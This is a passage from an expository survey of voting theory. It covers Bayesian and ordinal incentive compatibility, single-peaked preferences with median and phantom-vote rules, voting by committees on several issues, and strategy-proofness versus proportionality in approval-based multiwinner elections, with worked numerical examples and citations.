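If the chair ranks a first and b second, the probability of losing a is either 2/21 or 0. If c is second, it is either 4/21 or 0. The chair will vote honestly under both rankings only if these probabilities are equal, so both must be 0. The probabilities also differ for a chair who ranks b first (1/21 and 6/21) or c first (3/21 and 5/21). The chair's favourite must therefore always win, which makes the chair a dictator. If the rule can use chance, setting α(b) = 1 and α(c) = 0.5 solves the problem for these beliefs.

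Letting the rule pick outside the core would not help. The chair's third choice could still win only when both colleagues preferred it to the chair's first choice. Chairs who rank the options a, b, c and b, a, c both put c last, so c must have the same chance of winning under both ballots, or one of these chairs would submit the other's. But that chance is either 0 or 4/21 under one ballot and either 0 or 6/21 under the other, so it must be 0 under both.

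Randomization also makes a difference in committees without a chair. In *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, Majumdar and Sen (2004) find that a deterministic OBIC rule must be dictatorial for typical independent priors. According to *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, however, with two voters and such priors there are anonymous and Pareto efficient probabilistic OBIC rules other than random dictatorships.

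### Beliefs close to a majority cycle

The majority committee has no veto player, so the theorem does not apply to it. d'Aspremont and Peleg show that restricting everyone's beliefs may still not be enough. In their example, all members have free beliefs that agree with one another.

Each member independently has their ranking from the cyclic profile with probability 1 − ε, and each of the five other rankings with probability ε/5. The members are thus nearly certain that their preferences form a cycle. A member who has their ranking from the cyclic profile has utilities 1 + δ, 1 and 0, as in the case of known preferences.

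Suppose again that c has a probability of at least 1/3 at the cyclic profile. Voting honestly then gives member 1 an expected utility of at most (2/3)(1 + δ) if the others have their expected rankings, as before, and at most 1 + δ otherwise. The false ballot b, a, c makes b certain whenever the others have their expected rankings, so its expected utility is at least the probability that they do.

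For a committee of n members, d'Aspremont and Peleg show that no representation is BIC for these utilities if

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ > (1 + δ)(2/3 + 2ⁿ⁻¹ε).

For n = 3, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the left side of the inequality is 0.99² = 0.9801 and the right side is 1.1 × (0.6667 + 0.04) = 0.7773. The inequality holds, so every representation of the majority committee gives someone a reason to lie.

The formula uses a generous upper limit for the value of honesty. Calculating that value directly gives at most

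0.9801 × (2/3) × 1.1 + 0.0199 × 1.1 ≈ 0.741.

Member 1 thus gains at least 0.239 by lying. The same direct calculation shows that member 1 still gains by lying if ε is 0.10, which leaves each member's ranking uncertain one time in ten. The problem can therefore arise even when members are not almost perfectly informed.

This failure is more serious than a failure of OBIC alone, because excluding implausible utility functions would not restore honesty. OBIC requires honesty under every utility function that fits a member's ranking, but here the scheme fails for a single, quite ordinary set of utilities, in which members like their second choice nearly as much as their first. The same construction applies to committees of any size in which one large member's votes fall just short of the quota, such as the committee of five in the section on majority cycles. d'Aspremont and Peleg conclude that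 no general existence theorem is possible, even when all members have free beliefs.

### Why the members report only rankings

Economists often approach such problems through the revelation principle. It states that a direct mechanism, which asks people for all their private information, can achieve anything another procedure achieves in equilibrium, with honesty as an equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design explains that researchers can look for the best direct mechanism and then translate it into a more realistic procedure. Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several others later extended it to games with beliefs.

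For the chair's committee, a direct mechanism would ask for the chair's whole type, so it could use the chair's beliefs and how much the chair likes the second choice, as well as the ranking. Under the rule in the first example, a chair who valued c at 0.9 was willing to accept a 0.4 chance of it, while one who valued it at 0.3 was not. A direct mechanism might be able to treat these two chairs differently, but a decision scheme must give them the same lottery if they submit the same ballot.

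d'Aspremont and Peleg reject this approach for two reasons. Voting procedures in real committees ask for rankings, not for utilities and beliefs. They also see no way to turn the direct mechanism back into a rule based on rankings while preserving each coalition's power. The result might give honest members good outcomes on average and still fail to guarantee that a winning coalition gets its shared favourite. They leave a precise comparison of the two approaches to future research.

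Using only rankings can reduce total utility. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) reviews several results on this point. With two alternatives and independent types, Azrieli and Kim (2014) found that the efficient BIC rules are weighted majority rules, which need only each member's preferred alternative. In a more general setting, Kim (2017) showed that a BIC rule can achieve higher total utility than any rule based on rankings if it also uses members' preferences between lotteries. Such a rule could distinguish a second choice that is nearly as good as the first from one that is barely better than the last, which is impossible from rankings alone.

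## Which beliefs make honest voting possible

The rule for the chair's committee needs a veto player, and its designer must know what that player believes. Many committees have no veto player and would rather use a familiar deterministic rule. Majumdar and Sen asked which of these rules are OBIC when members' beliefs about the others do not depend on their own rankings. If members think all rankings are equally likely, many rules are OBIC, including the Borda rule. For almost all other beliefs of this kind, only dictatorships are OBIC.

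### When all rankings are equally likely

Suppose two members choose among a, b and c by the Borda rule, which gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. If alternatives tie, the one that member 1 ranks highest wins. The table shows the winner for two of member 2's possible ballots.

| Member 1's ranking | Winner if member 2 reports a, b, c | Winner if member 2 reports a, c, b |
|---|---|---|
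| a, b, c | a | a |
| a, c, b | a | a |
| b, a, c | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b |
| c, a, b | a | c |
| c, b, a | c | c |

If member 1's six rankings are equally likely, then whichever ballot member 2 casts, the alternative ranked first on it wins with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3 and the last with probability 1/6. For example, changing the ballot from a, b, c to a, c, b leaves a's chance at 1/2 and exchanges the chances of b and c.

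A lie can therefore only change which alternative gets which of these probabilities. An honest ballot already gives the largest probability to member 2's favourite and the smallest to their least favourite, so no lie can help, whatever the utilities. For member 1, whom the tie-break favours, the probabilities are 5/6, 1/6 and 0, and lying cannot help for the same reason.

The argument works for any neutral and monotonic rule. If all rankings are equally likely, renaming the alternatives on the others' ballots does not change the probability of those ballots. Under a neutral rule, an alternative's chance of winning therefore depends only on its place on the member's own ballot. Monotonicity ensures that a higher place gives at least as good a chance as a lower one. Bhargava and colleagues note that this covers every rule that awards points by position, provided that its tie-break is also neutral.

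### What a small tilt does

Now suppose member 2 thinks member 1 has the ranking b, a, c with probability 0.18, the ranking c, a, b with probability 0.16, and each of the other four rankings with probability 0.165. The ballot a, b, c elects a with probability 0.49, and the ballot a, c, b elects a with probability 0.51. If member 2's true ranking is a, b, c, and member 2 values b hardly more than c, member 2 gains by swapping b and c on the ballot.

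Shifting the probabilities the other way would not help, because a member 2 whose true ranking is a, c, b would then gain by reporting a, b, c. Under independent beliefs, both types of member 2 assign the same probabilities to member 1's rankings, so both are honest only if b, a, c and c, a, b are equally likely.

In general, any two ballots with the same k alternatives on top, in any order, must give those alternatives the same total chance of winning. Either one of them wins against exactly the same ballots of the other members in both cases, or two different sets of the other members' ballots happen to have the same probability. A belief is generic if it has no such coincidences, and almost every independent belief is generic. Majumdar and Sen prove that, with three or more alternatives and a generic independent belief, dictatorships are the only unanimous deterministic rules that meet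 this equal-chance condition.

The theorem can hold even when members have little to gain by lying. In the example, let member 2's utilities be 1 for a, v for b and 0 for c. Swapping b and c changes the member's expected utility by 0.02 − 0.18v, so it helps only if v is below 1/9, and the gain is never more than 0.02. Even a gain this small violates OBIC. A committee whose members know almost nothing about one another could probably use the Borda rule without much trouble.

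Debasis Mishra extended the result in 2016 to committees where members can hold only some rankings. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in restricted domains* shows that for generic independent beliefs, a deterministic rule is OBIC and monotonic in the above sense if and only if it is strategy-proof. The equivalence holds under several kinds of restriction, including single-peaked preferences. Some of these restrictions allow good strategy-proof rules, but relaxing strategy-proofness to OBIC still adds no monotonic rules.

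### Adjusting the probabilities

When tilted beliefs break the equalities, a rule that uses chance can restore them. Suppose that when member 1 reports b, a, c and member 2 reports a, c, b, the rule now picks a with probability 8/9 and b with probability 1/9. With the tilted beliefs, the ballot a, c, b then elects a with probability 0.33 + 0.18 × 8/9 = 0.49, the same as the ballot a, b, c. Other pairs of ballots need their own adjustments, and correcting one pair can break the equality for another.

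For two voters, some anonymous and Pareto efficient lotteries other than random dictatorship are OBIC for generic independent priors. *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* finds that if the rule must also be neutral, only random dictatorship remains with three alternatives, but other rules remain with four or more. *Some further results on random OBIC rules* (2024) finds that for each prior in a class that includes the generic ones, there is an OBIC rule that, unlike a random dictatorship, sometimes picks a compromise.

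Karmokar and Roy seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The structure of (local) ordinal Bayesian incentive compatible random rules*. They prove that if voters may hold any ranking, then for almost all priors, every unanimous rule that is locally OBIC is a random dictatorship. A locally OBIC rule has to prevent only lies that differ slightly from the honest ballot, so the result also covers every unanimous OBIC rule.

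The rule for the chair's committee suggests how both findings can be true. For any independent beliefs the chair holds, some values of α(b) and α(c) make the rule OBIC, but any fixed pair of positive values fails for almost all beliefs. Randomization therefore helps a designer only if they can fit the lottery to a known prior.

### Members who expect others to agree with them

People often take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Bhargava and colleagues call a member's beliefs positively correlated if, for every k, the member thinks the others are more likely to all share the member's own top k alternatives than to all share any other top k. A member who ranks a first, b second and c third must think it more likely that all the others rank a first than that they all rank b first, or that they all rank c first. The member must also think that a and b are the most likely pair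 for all the others to have as their top two. The definition does not restrict what the member expects when the others disagree among themselves.

Correlation helps because a member's beliefs about the others' rankings can then depend on their own ranking. In the two-member Borda example, if member 2's ranking is a, b, c, honesty requires them to think that c, a, b is at least as likely as b, a, c. If their ranking is a, c, b, they must think the reverse. With correlated beliefs, both conditions can hold strictly, so honesty is still best if the beliefs are slightly different from those assumed. Bhargava and colleagues prove that every neutral, monotonic and unanimous deterministic rule is OBIC for some correlated beliefs, which can be arbitrarily close to treating all rankings as equally likely. The rule also remains OBIC for all beliefs near enough to these, a property called local robustness.

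They also proposed a test for local robustness that does not require the rule to be neutral. If a lie helps a member against some ballots of the others, it must hurt against some other ballots, and no choice of utilities may make the loss negligible compared with the gain. Every unanimous rule that passes is locally robust for some correlated beliefs. They also claimed the converse, that every locally robust rule passes, but Bose and Roy (2022), in *Correction to “Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs”*, show that the proof omits a case. Their counterexample, with two voters and three alternatives, includes a possible gain that no single loss offsets but a sequence of losses against different ballots does. The correction does not affect the result that unanimous rules passing the test are locally robust.

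These results can rely on strange beliefs. The proof for the general test uses members who think it more likely than not that everyone else has exactly their own ranking. In the Borda example, a member who ranks the alternatives a, b, c must consider c, a, b at least as likely as b, a, c, even though c, a, b is two swaps away from the member's own ranking and b, a, c is only one. A member who expects others to have similar rankings would normally consider b, a, c more likely.

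Under the Mallows model, suppose member 2's own ranking a, b, c is the reference, and each swap halves the probability. Then a wins with probability 0.67 if member 2 votes honestly and 0.76 if member 2 submits a, c, b. If the others are likely to have similar tastes, a member's second choice is probably the main rival to the first, so ranking it last makes the first choice more likely to win. The same lie worked in the opening Borda example, but here member 2 does not need to know the other ballot.

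Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, therefore start from plausible beliefs and look for rules that are OBIC under them. With three alternatives, they find that the Borda rule fails for Mallows beliefs with two or more voters. For all but the weakest correlation, every other rule that awards points by position, except plurality, also fails once there are enough voters. Two rules based on pairwise majorities failed in most of the cases they calculated, which had up to 50 voters. Plurality is OBIC for the Mallows model and two other standard models, whether voters treat their own ranking as the truth or only as a clue to it.

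The proof for plurality starts with a voter who ranks a first and considers voting for b. For every set of vote totals at which this would help, exchanging the totals of a and b gives another at which it would hurt at least as much. The voter thinks that a is at least as likely to be ahead of b as behind by the same margin, so the possible losses outweigh the gains.

This assumption excludes voters who know that their favourite has no chance, like the fifth member in the earlier plurality example. The result is therefore reassuring for a secret ballot among people who have not discussed the vote, but much less so after a straw poll.

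Majumdar and Sen (2021), in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, require a voting rule to make honesty optimal under all positively correlated beliefs at once. A member's beliefs are positively correlated if the member thinks others are more likely to have rankings close to the member's own than rankings further away. The paper measures the distance between two rankings by counting swaps, as in the Mallows model, an approach that Bhargava and colleagues set out in a 2011 working paper. The requirement is weaker than strategy-proofness, but a deterministic rule that meets it and is Pareto efficient must still be dictatorial.

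Dropping the efficiency requirement allows a rule that keeps a default alternative x unless every member ranks the same other alternative first. The rule is not strategy-proof, because a member who ranks a, b, x and knows that all the others rank b first can get b instead of x by also ranking b first. But a member with positively correlated beliefs thinks the others are more likely to all rank a first than to all rank b first, so an honest ballot has the better chance of avoiding x. The rule is inefficient because x wins whenever two members rank a, b, x and a third ranks b, a, x, though all three prefer both a and b to x. Halpern and colleagues call the rule clearly impractical, although committees that need unanimity to change a policy work in much the same way.

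Plurality is Pareto efficient and not dictatorial, but it does not contradict this theorem. Majumdar and Sen's definition restricts beliefs only in exceptional cases, whereas Halpern and colleagues also restrict how a member expects a divided vote to turn out.

### Using the strength of preferences

A rule gains nothing by also asking members for their utilities when there are two alternatives and preferences are independent, because Azrieli and Kim showed that efficient BIC rules are then weighted majority rules. A member who prefers *a* wants the greatest possible chance of *a*, however strong the preference is. If reporting a strong preference raised that chance, everyone who preferred *a* would report one.

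With three alternatives, a member may have to accept a smaller chance of their first choice to get a better chance of their second. *Ordinal Versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim 2013), the working paper behind the 2017 article, uses this trade-off. Each member's utility is 1 for the first choice, v for the second and 0 for the last. The paper assumes that members' utilities are independent and that no alternative is more likely than another to be popular. Among rules that use only rankings, the best for total utility gives each position in a member's ranking a score equal to its average utility. If v averages 1/2 for every member, this is the Borda rule, and honest voting is an equilibrium.

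Kim shows that another BIC rule does better if the members' utilities all have the same distribution. Each member gives 1 point to their first choice and none to their last, and chooses whether to give A or B points to their second, where B is larger than A. Suppose that giving B instead of A lowers the first choice's chance of winning by x and the last choice's by y. The second choice's chance rises by x + y, so the member's expected utility changes by

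v(x + y) − x.

The member gains if v is greater than x/(x + y). Members who like their second choice well enough will therefore give it B points, and the others will give it A. Setting A = 0 and B = 1 gives approval voting with three alternatives. The Borda rule sets A = B = 1/2, so members cannot express how much they like their second choice.

Such a rule uses only whether v is above or below a cut-off. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* shows that no rule can make full use of members' utilities and keep them honest. An efficient rule is BIC if and only if it is dictatorial. A rule is efficient here if no other rule would give some member a higher expected utility and no member a lower one, supposing that everyone was honest under both. The theorem holds for any number of alternatives and for correlated preferences, as long as every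 combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is possible.

The proof first shows that an efficient rule must add up the members' utilities with fixed weights and pick the alternative with the highest total. Unless one member has all the weight, some member has a positive weight of at most half. That member can gain by reporting a utility of 1 for their best alternative and 0 for their worst. For example, suppose two members have equal weights. Member 1's utilities are 0.7 for a and 0.4 for b, and member 2's are 0.2 and 0.6. If both report honestly, b wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If member 1 reports 1 and 0 instead, a wins by 1.2 to 0.6. This exaggeration can never hurt member 1, because it raises a's total and lowers b's.

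Kim's rule is consistent with this theorem. It yields less total utility than would be possible if members revealed their utilities without needing an incentive. Committees that decide many similar issues may come closer to that benchmark. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that a rule can link the decisions by requiring each member's reports across all issues to match the expected distribution of utilities, so that no member can claim every issue is vital.

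### If the designer does not know the beliefs

Many of these rules assume that the designer knows the members' beliefs, which in practice nobody does. The Wilson doctrine, named after a 1987 article by the economist Robert Wilson, is the principle that a procedure should not depend on such detailed knowledge. Local robustness is an attempt to follow this principle, because it requires the designer to know the beliefs only approximately.

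This reply fails for independent beliefs because any group of them, however close together, contains generic ones. Dictatorship is therefore the only unanimous deterministic rule that is OBIC for every belief in the group. Dasgupta and Mishra find a similar problem in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model*, which studies lotteries that assign one object to each person. One such method, the probabilistic serial mechanism, lets everyone take shares of their favourite remaining object at the same speed until it runs out. A person's share of an object is their probability of receiving it.

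Suppose persons 1 and 3 rank three objects in the order c, a, b, and person 2 ranks them a, b, c. Persons 1 and 3 each take half of c while person 2 takes half of a. All three then divide the rest of a, and then b. The table shows how person 1 can reduce the chance of getting b, their worst object, by reporting a, c, b.

| Person 1's report | Chance of c | Chance of a | Chance of b |
|---|---|---|---|
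| c, a, b (honest) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| a, c, b (false) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If all rankings are equally likely, the relabelling argument applies again, and the mechanism is OBIC. But Dasgupta and Mishra prove that a monotonic mechanism must be strategy-proof if it is OBIC for all independent priors near a given one, with the same prior for everyone. With four or more people, no mechanism that is robust in this way can both treat people with identical rankings equally and be ordinally efficient, a stronger condition than never producing a wasteful final assignment. The conclusion is less severe than in voting, because some reasonable assignment methods are strategy-proof, such as drawing a random order and letting people choose in turn.

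Useful rules can be locally robust when beliefs are correlated, but the designer still has to know roughly what the beliefs are. Majumdar and Sen (2021) prove that knowing only that beliefs are positively correlated is not enough for an efficient deterministic rule. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive-compatible voting rules with correlated belief under betweenness property* (Bose and Roy, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for local robustness when positive and negative correlation occur together, so members need not all expect agreement.

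The members' required beliefs may also be inconsistent with one another. Bhargava and colleagues describe a rule for two members that passes their test, although no common prior makes honesty strictly better than every lie that could change the result. The members must start from different views of how likely each profile is, but Bhargava and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the difference can be arbitrarily small.

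The objection is strongest against rules whose probabilities the designer must match exactly to the members' beliefs. It is weaker against plurality, which requires only that members expect their favourite to do at least as well as any rival. It also matters less if a committee can tolerate temptations to vote dishonestly as small as the one in the tilted Borda example.

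## Single-peaked and separable preferences

The theorems so far apply when members may rank the alternatives in any order. On some questions, members don't hold all of the possible rankings. For example, a member who wants a budget of €30,000 is unlikely to prefer €90,000 to €40,000. If a committee can rely on such patterns, honest voting can be every member's best choice whatever the others do, without a dictator, a lottery or any assumption about beliefs.

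Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each member likes them less as they get further from the member's favourite, the peak, in either direction. The line must be the same for all members. The condition doesn't restrict how a member ranks alternatives on opposite sides of the peak, so a member whose peak is 30 may prefer 20 to 40 or 40 to 20. The economist Duncan Black introduced the condition in 1948. Elkind, Lackner and Peters explain in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) that a line with m alternatives allows 2ᵐ⁻¹ single-peaked rankings. This is four of the six rankings of three alternatives, but only 512 of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten.

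If voters' preferences are single-peaked along a line, no voter ranks the middle one of any three alternatives last. This rules out the cyclic profile, in which each of the three alternatives is last on some voter's ballot.

### The median peak

Suppose five members must set a budget between 0 and 100, in thousands of euros, and their peaks are 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. The median peak is 30. The members with peaks of 30, 70 and 90 prefer 30 to any lower budget, and the members with peaks of 10, 20 and 30 prefer 30 to any higher budget. The median is therefore the Condorcet winner. With an even number of members there are two middle peaks, and no budget between them loses a pairwise vote.

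Under the median rule, each member reports a peak and the committee adopts the median. The member whose peak is 30 already gets their preferred budget. The member whose peak is 10 wants a smaller budget, but reporting 0 leaves the median at 30, and reporting anything above 30 raises it. Likewise, members who want a larger budget can only leave the result unchanged or lower it by misreporting. Nor can a group misreport in a way that benefits all its members. To push the budget below 30, the group must include someone whose peak is 30 or more, and that person would be worse off.

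The mean, by contrast, can be manipulated. It is 44 if everyone reports honestly, but the member with the peak of 70 can raise it to 50 by reporting 100.

Elkind and colleagues give a more general reason why the median rule works. Suppose a is the Condorcet winner, and a member who prefers b submits a false ballot. The majority that prefers a to b does not include this member, so the lie leaves that majority intact and b cannot become the Condorcet winner. Picking the Condorcet winner is therefore strategy-proof on any set of profiles in which every profile has one.

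The argument requires members' preferences to be single-peaked. Suppose the member with the peak of 70 wants the money for a bridge, and would rather spend nothing than pay for half of it. This member prefers 20 to 30, and can get 20 by reporting a peak of 0. The lie helps only for some combinations of the other members' reported peaks. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, call a manipulation obvious if it improves either the best or the worst result a member could get across all possible reports by the others. The median rule for five members has no obvious manipulations, even if members can rank the outcomes in any order.

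Placing the options on a shared line is not enough if voters' preferences are not single-peaked. When a town chooses a site for a polluting factory along a road, each resident has a worst point and prefers sites further from it. For such preferences, according to Elkind and colleagues, a strategy-proof rule can choose between at most two sites, the two ends of the road.

### Phantom votes

A committee may want a rule other than the median, such as one that requires four votes out of five to increase spending. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that, on a fixed line, a rule for n members is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof if and only if it picks the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed points. These fixed points are called phantom votes, a name that Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices*, trace to a 1983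 paper by Border and Jordan.

Phantoms act like extra members who never change their ballots, so they give the real members no new way to gain by lying. The committee of five has four of them. If they are at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the nine votes in order are

10, 20, 20, 30, **40**, 60, 70, 80, 90,

and the budget is 40 instead of 30. The table shows what other phantoms would do with the same five peaks.

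| Phantoms | Budget | Members who must want a higher budget to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | Three |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20 | Four |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | All five |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | One up to 20, two up to 40, three up to 60, four up to 80, five beyond |

In the last row, the required support grows with the amount. Two members want at least 40, which is enough support for a budget of 40 but no higher. If all members wanted either 0 or 100, this rule would set the budget in proportion to the number who wanted 100, so two votes for 100 would give 40. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) proves that spacing the phantoms evenly is the only way to make a strategy-proof rule proportional in this sense.

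The evenly spaced phantoms also give a result of 40, near the mean of 44. If the committee used the mean instead and everyone exaggerated as far as possible, three members would report 0 and two would report 100. The result would be 40, the same budget the phantoms produce without exaggeration, and no member could get a better result by changing only their own report.

Moulin also described the strategy-proof rules that treat members unequally. One kind takes the lowest peak in each winning coalition and picks the highest of these values. In the chair's committee, where the chair needs one of two colleagues, suppose the chair's peak is 40 and the colleagues' peaks are 20 and 70. The chair's coalition with the first colleague has a lowest peak of 20 and the one with the second has a lowest peak of 40, so the budget is 40. If the second colleague's peak were 30, the budget would be 30, which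 the chair could not raise alone and would not want to lower.

This rule represents the chair's committee. When the members of a winning coalition share a peak, that peak wins, because every other winning coalition in a proper committee includes at least one of them. A coalition that is not winning cannot guarantee a budget above 0, because the others may all want 0. The same construction works for every proper committee in which all the members together can win. With unrestricted rankings and three or more alternatives, d'Aspremont and Peleg found strategy-proof representations only for committees with a single minimal winning coalition, and those representations needed a lottery. Neither limit applies when preferences are single-peaked on a shared line, though this rule favours low budgets unless all the members of some winning coalition want more.

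### Several yes-or-no issues

Many committees must choose a set of items instead of a point on a line. A club may admit any number of its candidates, and a legislature may pass any number of the bills before it. With k items there are 2ᵏ possible sets, so even two items give four alternatives.

A member's preferences over these sets are separable if adding a given item always improves the set or always makes it worse, whatever else the set contains. With two items, eight of the 24 rankings of the four sets are separable. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, found all the rules that are strategy-proof for separable preferences and allow every set to win. Each of these rules gives every item its own family of winning coalitions, and accepts an item if the members who want it form one of them.

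Honest voting is best under such a rule because a vote on one item affects only that item. The member faces a series of the two-alternative votes discussed earlier and can vote on each without guessing how the others will turn out. The families may differ from item to item, so a club could admit ordinary members by simple majority and require the treasurer's consent for anyone who asks for a reduced fee. If the rule is anonymous, each item has a quota.

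These rules can produce results that everyone dislikes. Suppose a three-member committee may hire x, y, both or neither, and each candidate needs only one supporter to be hired. The firm can afford only one new salary, so the two decisions are linked.

| Member | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x only | neither | y only | both |
| 2 | y only | neither | x only | both |
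| 3 | neither | x only | y only | both |

Member 1 supports x and member 2 supports y, so the firm hires both, the outcome all three members rank last. Honest voting is also no longer always a member's best strategy. If member 1 expects the firm to hire y, member 1 should vote against x, because member 1 prefers hiring y alone to hiring both.

The members' preferences in this example are not separable, because member 1 wants x only if the firm does not hire y. Bad results can also occur with separable preferences. Suppose instead that member 1 values x at 1 and y at −2, member 2 values x at −2 and y at 1, and member 3 values each at −1. The firm again hires both, which gives the members totals of −1, −1 and −2, although hiring neither would give everyone 0. Here member 1 cannot gain by dropping x, because the firm would then hire only y, which member 1 values at −2.

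Simple majority avoids this particular failure. With three members and two items, each vote goes against at most one member, so at least one member gets both of the results they wanted. With three items the protection disappears:

| Member | x | y | z | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Every item passes by two votes to one, but every member would prefer that none pass. They could agree to reject all three, but any two members would then gain by passing the item they both like. Among rules of this kind, only dictatorial ones are always Pareto efficient when there are three or more items. This is a drawback, though a smaller one for committees whose members rarely feel much more strongly about the items they oppose than about those they support.

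When preferences may be linked, the quota affects how easily a member can spot a profitable lie. Arribillaga and Bonifacio show that voting by quota has no obvious manipulations, even for arbitrary preferences over sets, exactly when every quota is at least 2 and at most n − 1. The hiring rule fails because a single member can force a candidate in. A member can then use a false ballot to rule out the outcome they most want to avoid, without knowing how anyone else will vote.

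### Several amounts at once

A committee that sets several amounts can take the median of each one separately. This rule, the coordinate-wise median, is strategy-proof if each member's best value for each amount does not depend on the other amounts and, on either side of that best value, the member prefers values closer to it. Phantoms can again shift each median. As Barberà, Massó and Neme note in *Voting by Committees under Constraints* (2005), several papers show that when the amounts can be combined freely, strategy-proof rules must choose each amount independently.

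Suppose three members set a budget for repairs and another for equipment:

| | Repairs | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1's ideal | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2's ideal | 4 | 10 |
| Member 3's ideal | 10 | 4 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |

The result is 4 for each budget, which is nobody's ideal. Suppose each member judges a result by its straight-line distance from their ideal. No one can gain by lying alone, but members 2 and 3 can gain by lying together. If both report 7 for each budget, both medians become 7, and the result's distance from each of their ideals falls from 6 to about 4.2. This could not happen with a single budget. Savaglio and Vannucci prove that when a committee sets several amounts at once, resistance to individual lies no longer guarantees resistance to group lies.

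The example also shows that the coordinate-wise median can lose a majority vote, here by two to one against the package of 7 and 7. Majority cycles also become possible again. Elkind and colleagues place three voters and three alternatives on a plane so that each voter prefers nearer alternatives and the majority preferences form a cycle. The coordinate-wise median still selects an outcome when there is a cycle, because it does not depend on comparisons between whole packages.

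### When some combinations are impossible

Deciding each issue separately works only if the committee can carry out every combination of results. Suppose three departments share a budget of 10, and three members propose the divisions (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5). Each proposal adds up to 10, but the median for every department is 5, so the three medians add up to 15.

Barberà and colleagues study this problem for sets of items. In one of their examples, a three-member committee may choose x, y or neither, but not both, and each member votes for their best feasible option. If an item needs only one vote to pass, both could pass. A quota of two prevents this, because passing both items would take four votes and the three members cast at most one each.

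The quota of 2 is still not strategy-proof. Suppose member 1 likes both items but prefers x, member 2 wants y, and member 3 wants neither. Honest voting gives each option one vote, so nothing passes. If member 1 votes for y instead, y passes, which member 1 prefers to nothing passing. No other quota or family of coalitions can help, because separable preferences allow all six rankings of x, y and neither. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore applies, and only a dictatorship is strategy-proof if all three outcomes can win.

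When constraints affect only some of the items, the committee can still vote on the others. Barberà and colleagues prove that any collection of feasible sets splits uniquely into blocks that the committee can decide independently. Suppose the committee may buy a projector only if it also buys a screen, but may buy a new carpet in any case. It can decide on the carpet by majority. The screen and projector form a block with three possible results, which members can rank in any order, so a strategy-proof rule must let one member decide that block.

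The 2005 paper calls its results for separable preferences quite negative, because almost any constraint leaves only dictatorial rules. The results are somewhat better if preferences are additive, meaning that a set's value is the sum of its items' values. Additivity is stronger than separability when there are at least three items. Separable preferences, unlike additive ones, allow a member to prefer x alone to y alone but prefer y and z together to x and z together. Whether additivity allows useful rules depends on which sets are feasible.

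### Electing a committee by approval ballots

A fixed number of seats also limits which sets can win. Suppose the voters are electing a committee, and each approves any number of candidates. The simplest rule, approval voting, fills the seats with the candidates who have the most approvals. No voter can get more approved candidates elected by lying, but a large minority may get none. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example with three seats, where five voters approve a, b and c, four approve only d, and the majority takes every seat.

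Proportional approval voting gives each voter 1 point for the first approved winner, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and elects the committee with the highest total. This protects minorities but rewards voters who hide their support for popular candidates. Suppose a committee has three seats, three voters approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. The winners are a, b and c. If one of the last two voters approves only d, the winners are a, b and d, and that voter gets all three candidates they support.

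Peters proves that no rule can avoid this conflict. The theorem, which first appeared in 2018, assumes at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of seats. No rule that always elects one definite committee can then meet three conditions:

- Strategy-proofness: by leaving approved candidates off the ballot, a voter can never keep all the approved winners they would have had and gain another.
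- Proportionality: suppose any two voters approve either exactly the same candidates or none in common. If a candidate is the sole choice of enough voters to fill one seat (a third of them for three seats), that candidate wins.
- Weak efficiency: a candidate whom nobody approves does not win if there are enough others to fill the seats.

Peters added the last condition in 2020 to repair a gap in the original proof. All three conditions are already weak, so it is hard to avoid the theorem by weakening them further.

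A computer search found the core of the proof, which uses three voters, three seats and four candidates. Voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves c, and voter 3 approves d. Proportionality gives seats to c and d, and we can suppose a gets the third. If voter 2 now also approves a, the winners must stay the same, or voter 2 would gain by leaving a off again. If voter 1 then drops a and approves only b, proportionality gives b a seat. The other two seats must go to c and d, because if a also kept its seat, voter 1 would have gained by dropping a. More steps of this kind lead back to the original ballots, where the rule would have to elect a different committee from the one we assumed.

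Some small elections avoid the conflict. Approval voting meets all the conditions when there is one seat, or when there are two seats and an odd number of voters. The search also found suitable rules for some small electorates whose size is not a multiple of the number of seats. Peters does not settle whether such exceptions exist for larger electorates, but proves that there are none under a stronger form of proportionality once the number of voters is at least the square of the number of seats.

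In *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) find a similar conflict for anonymous rules when voters approve parties, each of which can take several seats. They avoid it by requiring only that a rule protect against lies from voters who approve none of the elected parties. Most common rules fail even this test, but Chamberlin–Courant approval voting, which gives as many voters as possible at least one representative they approve, passes it.

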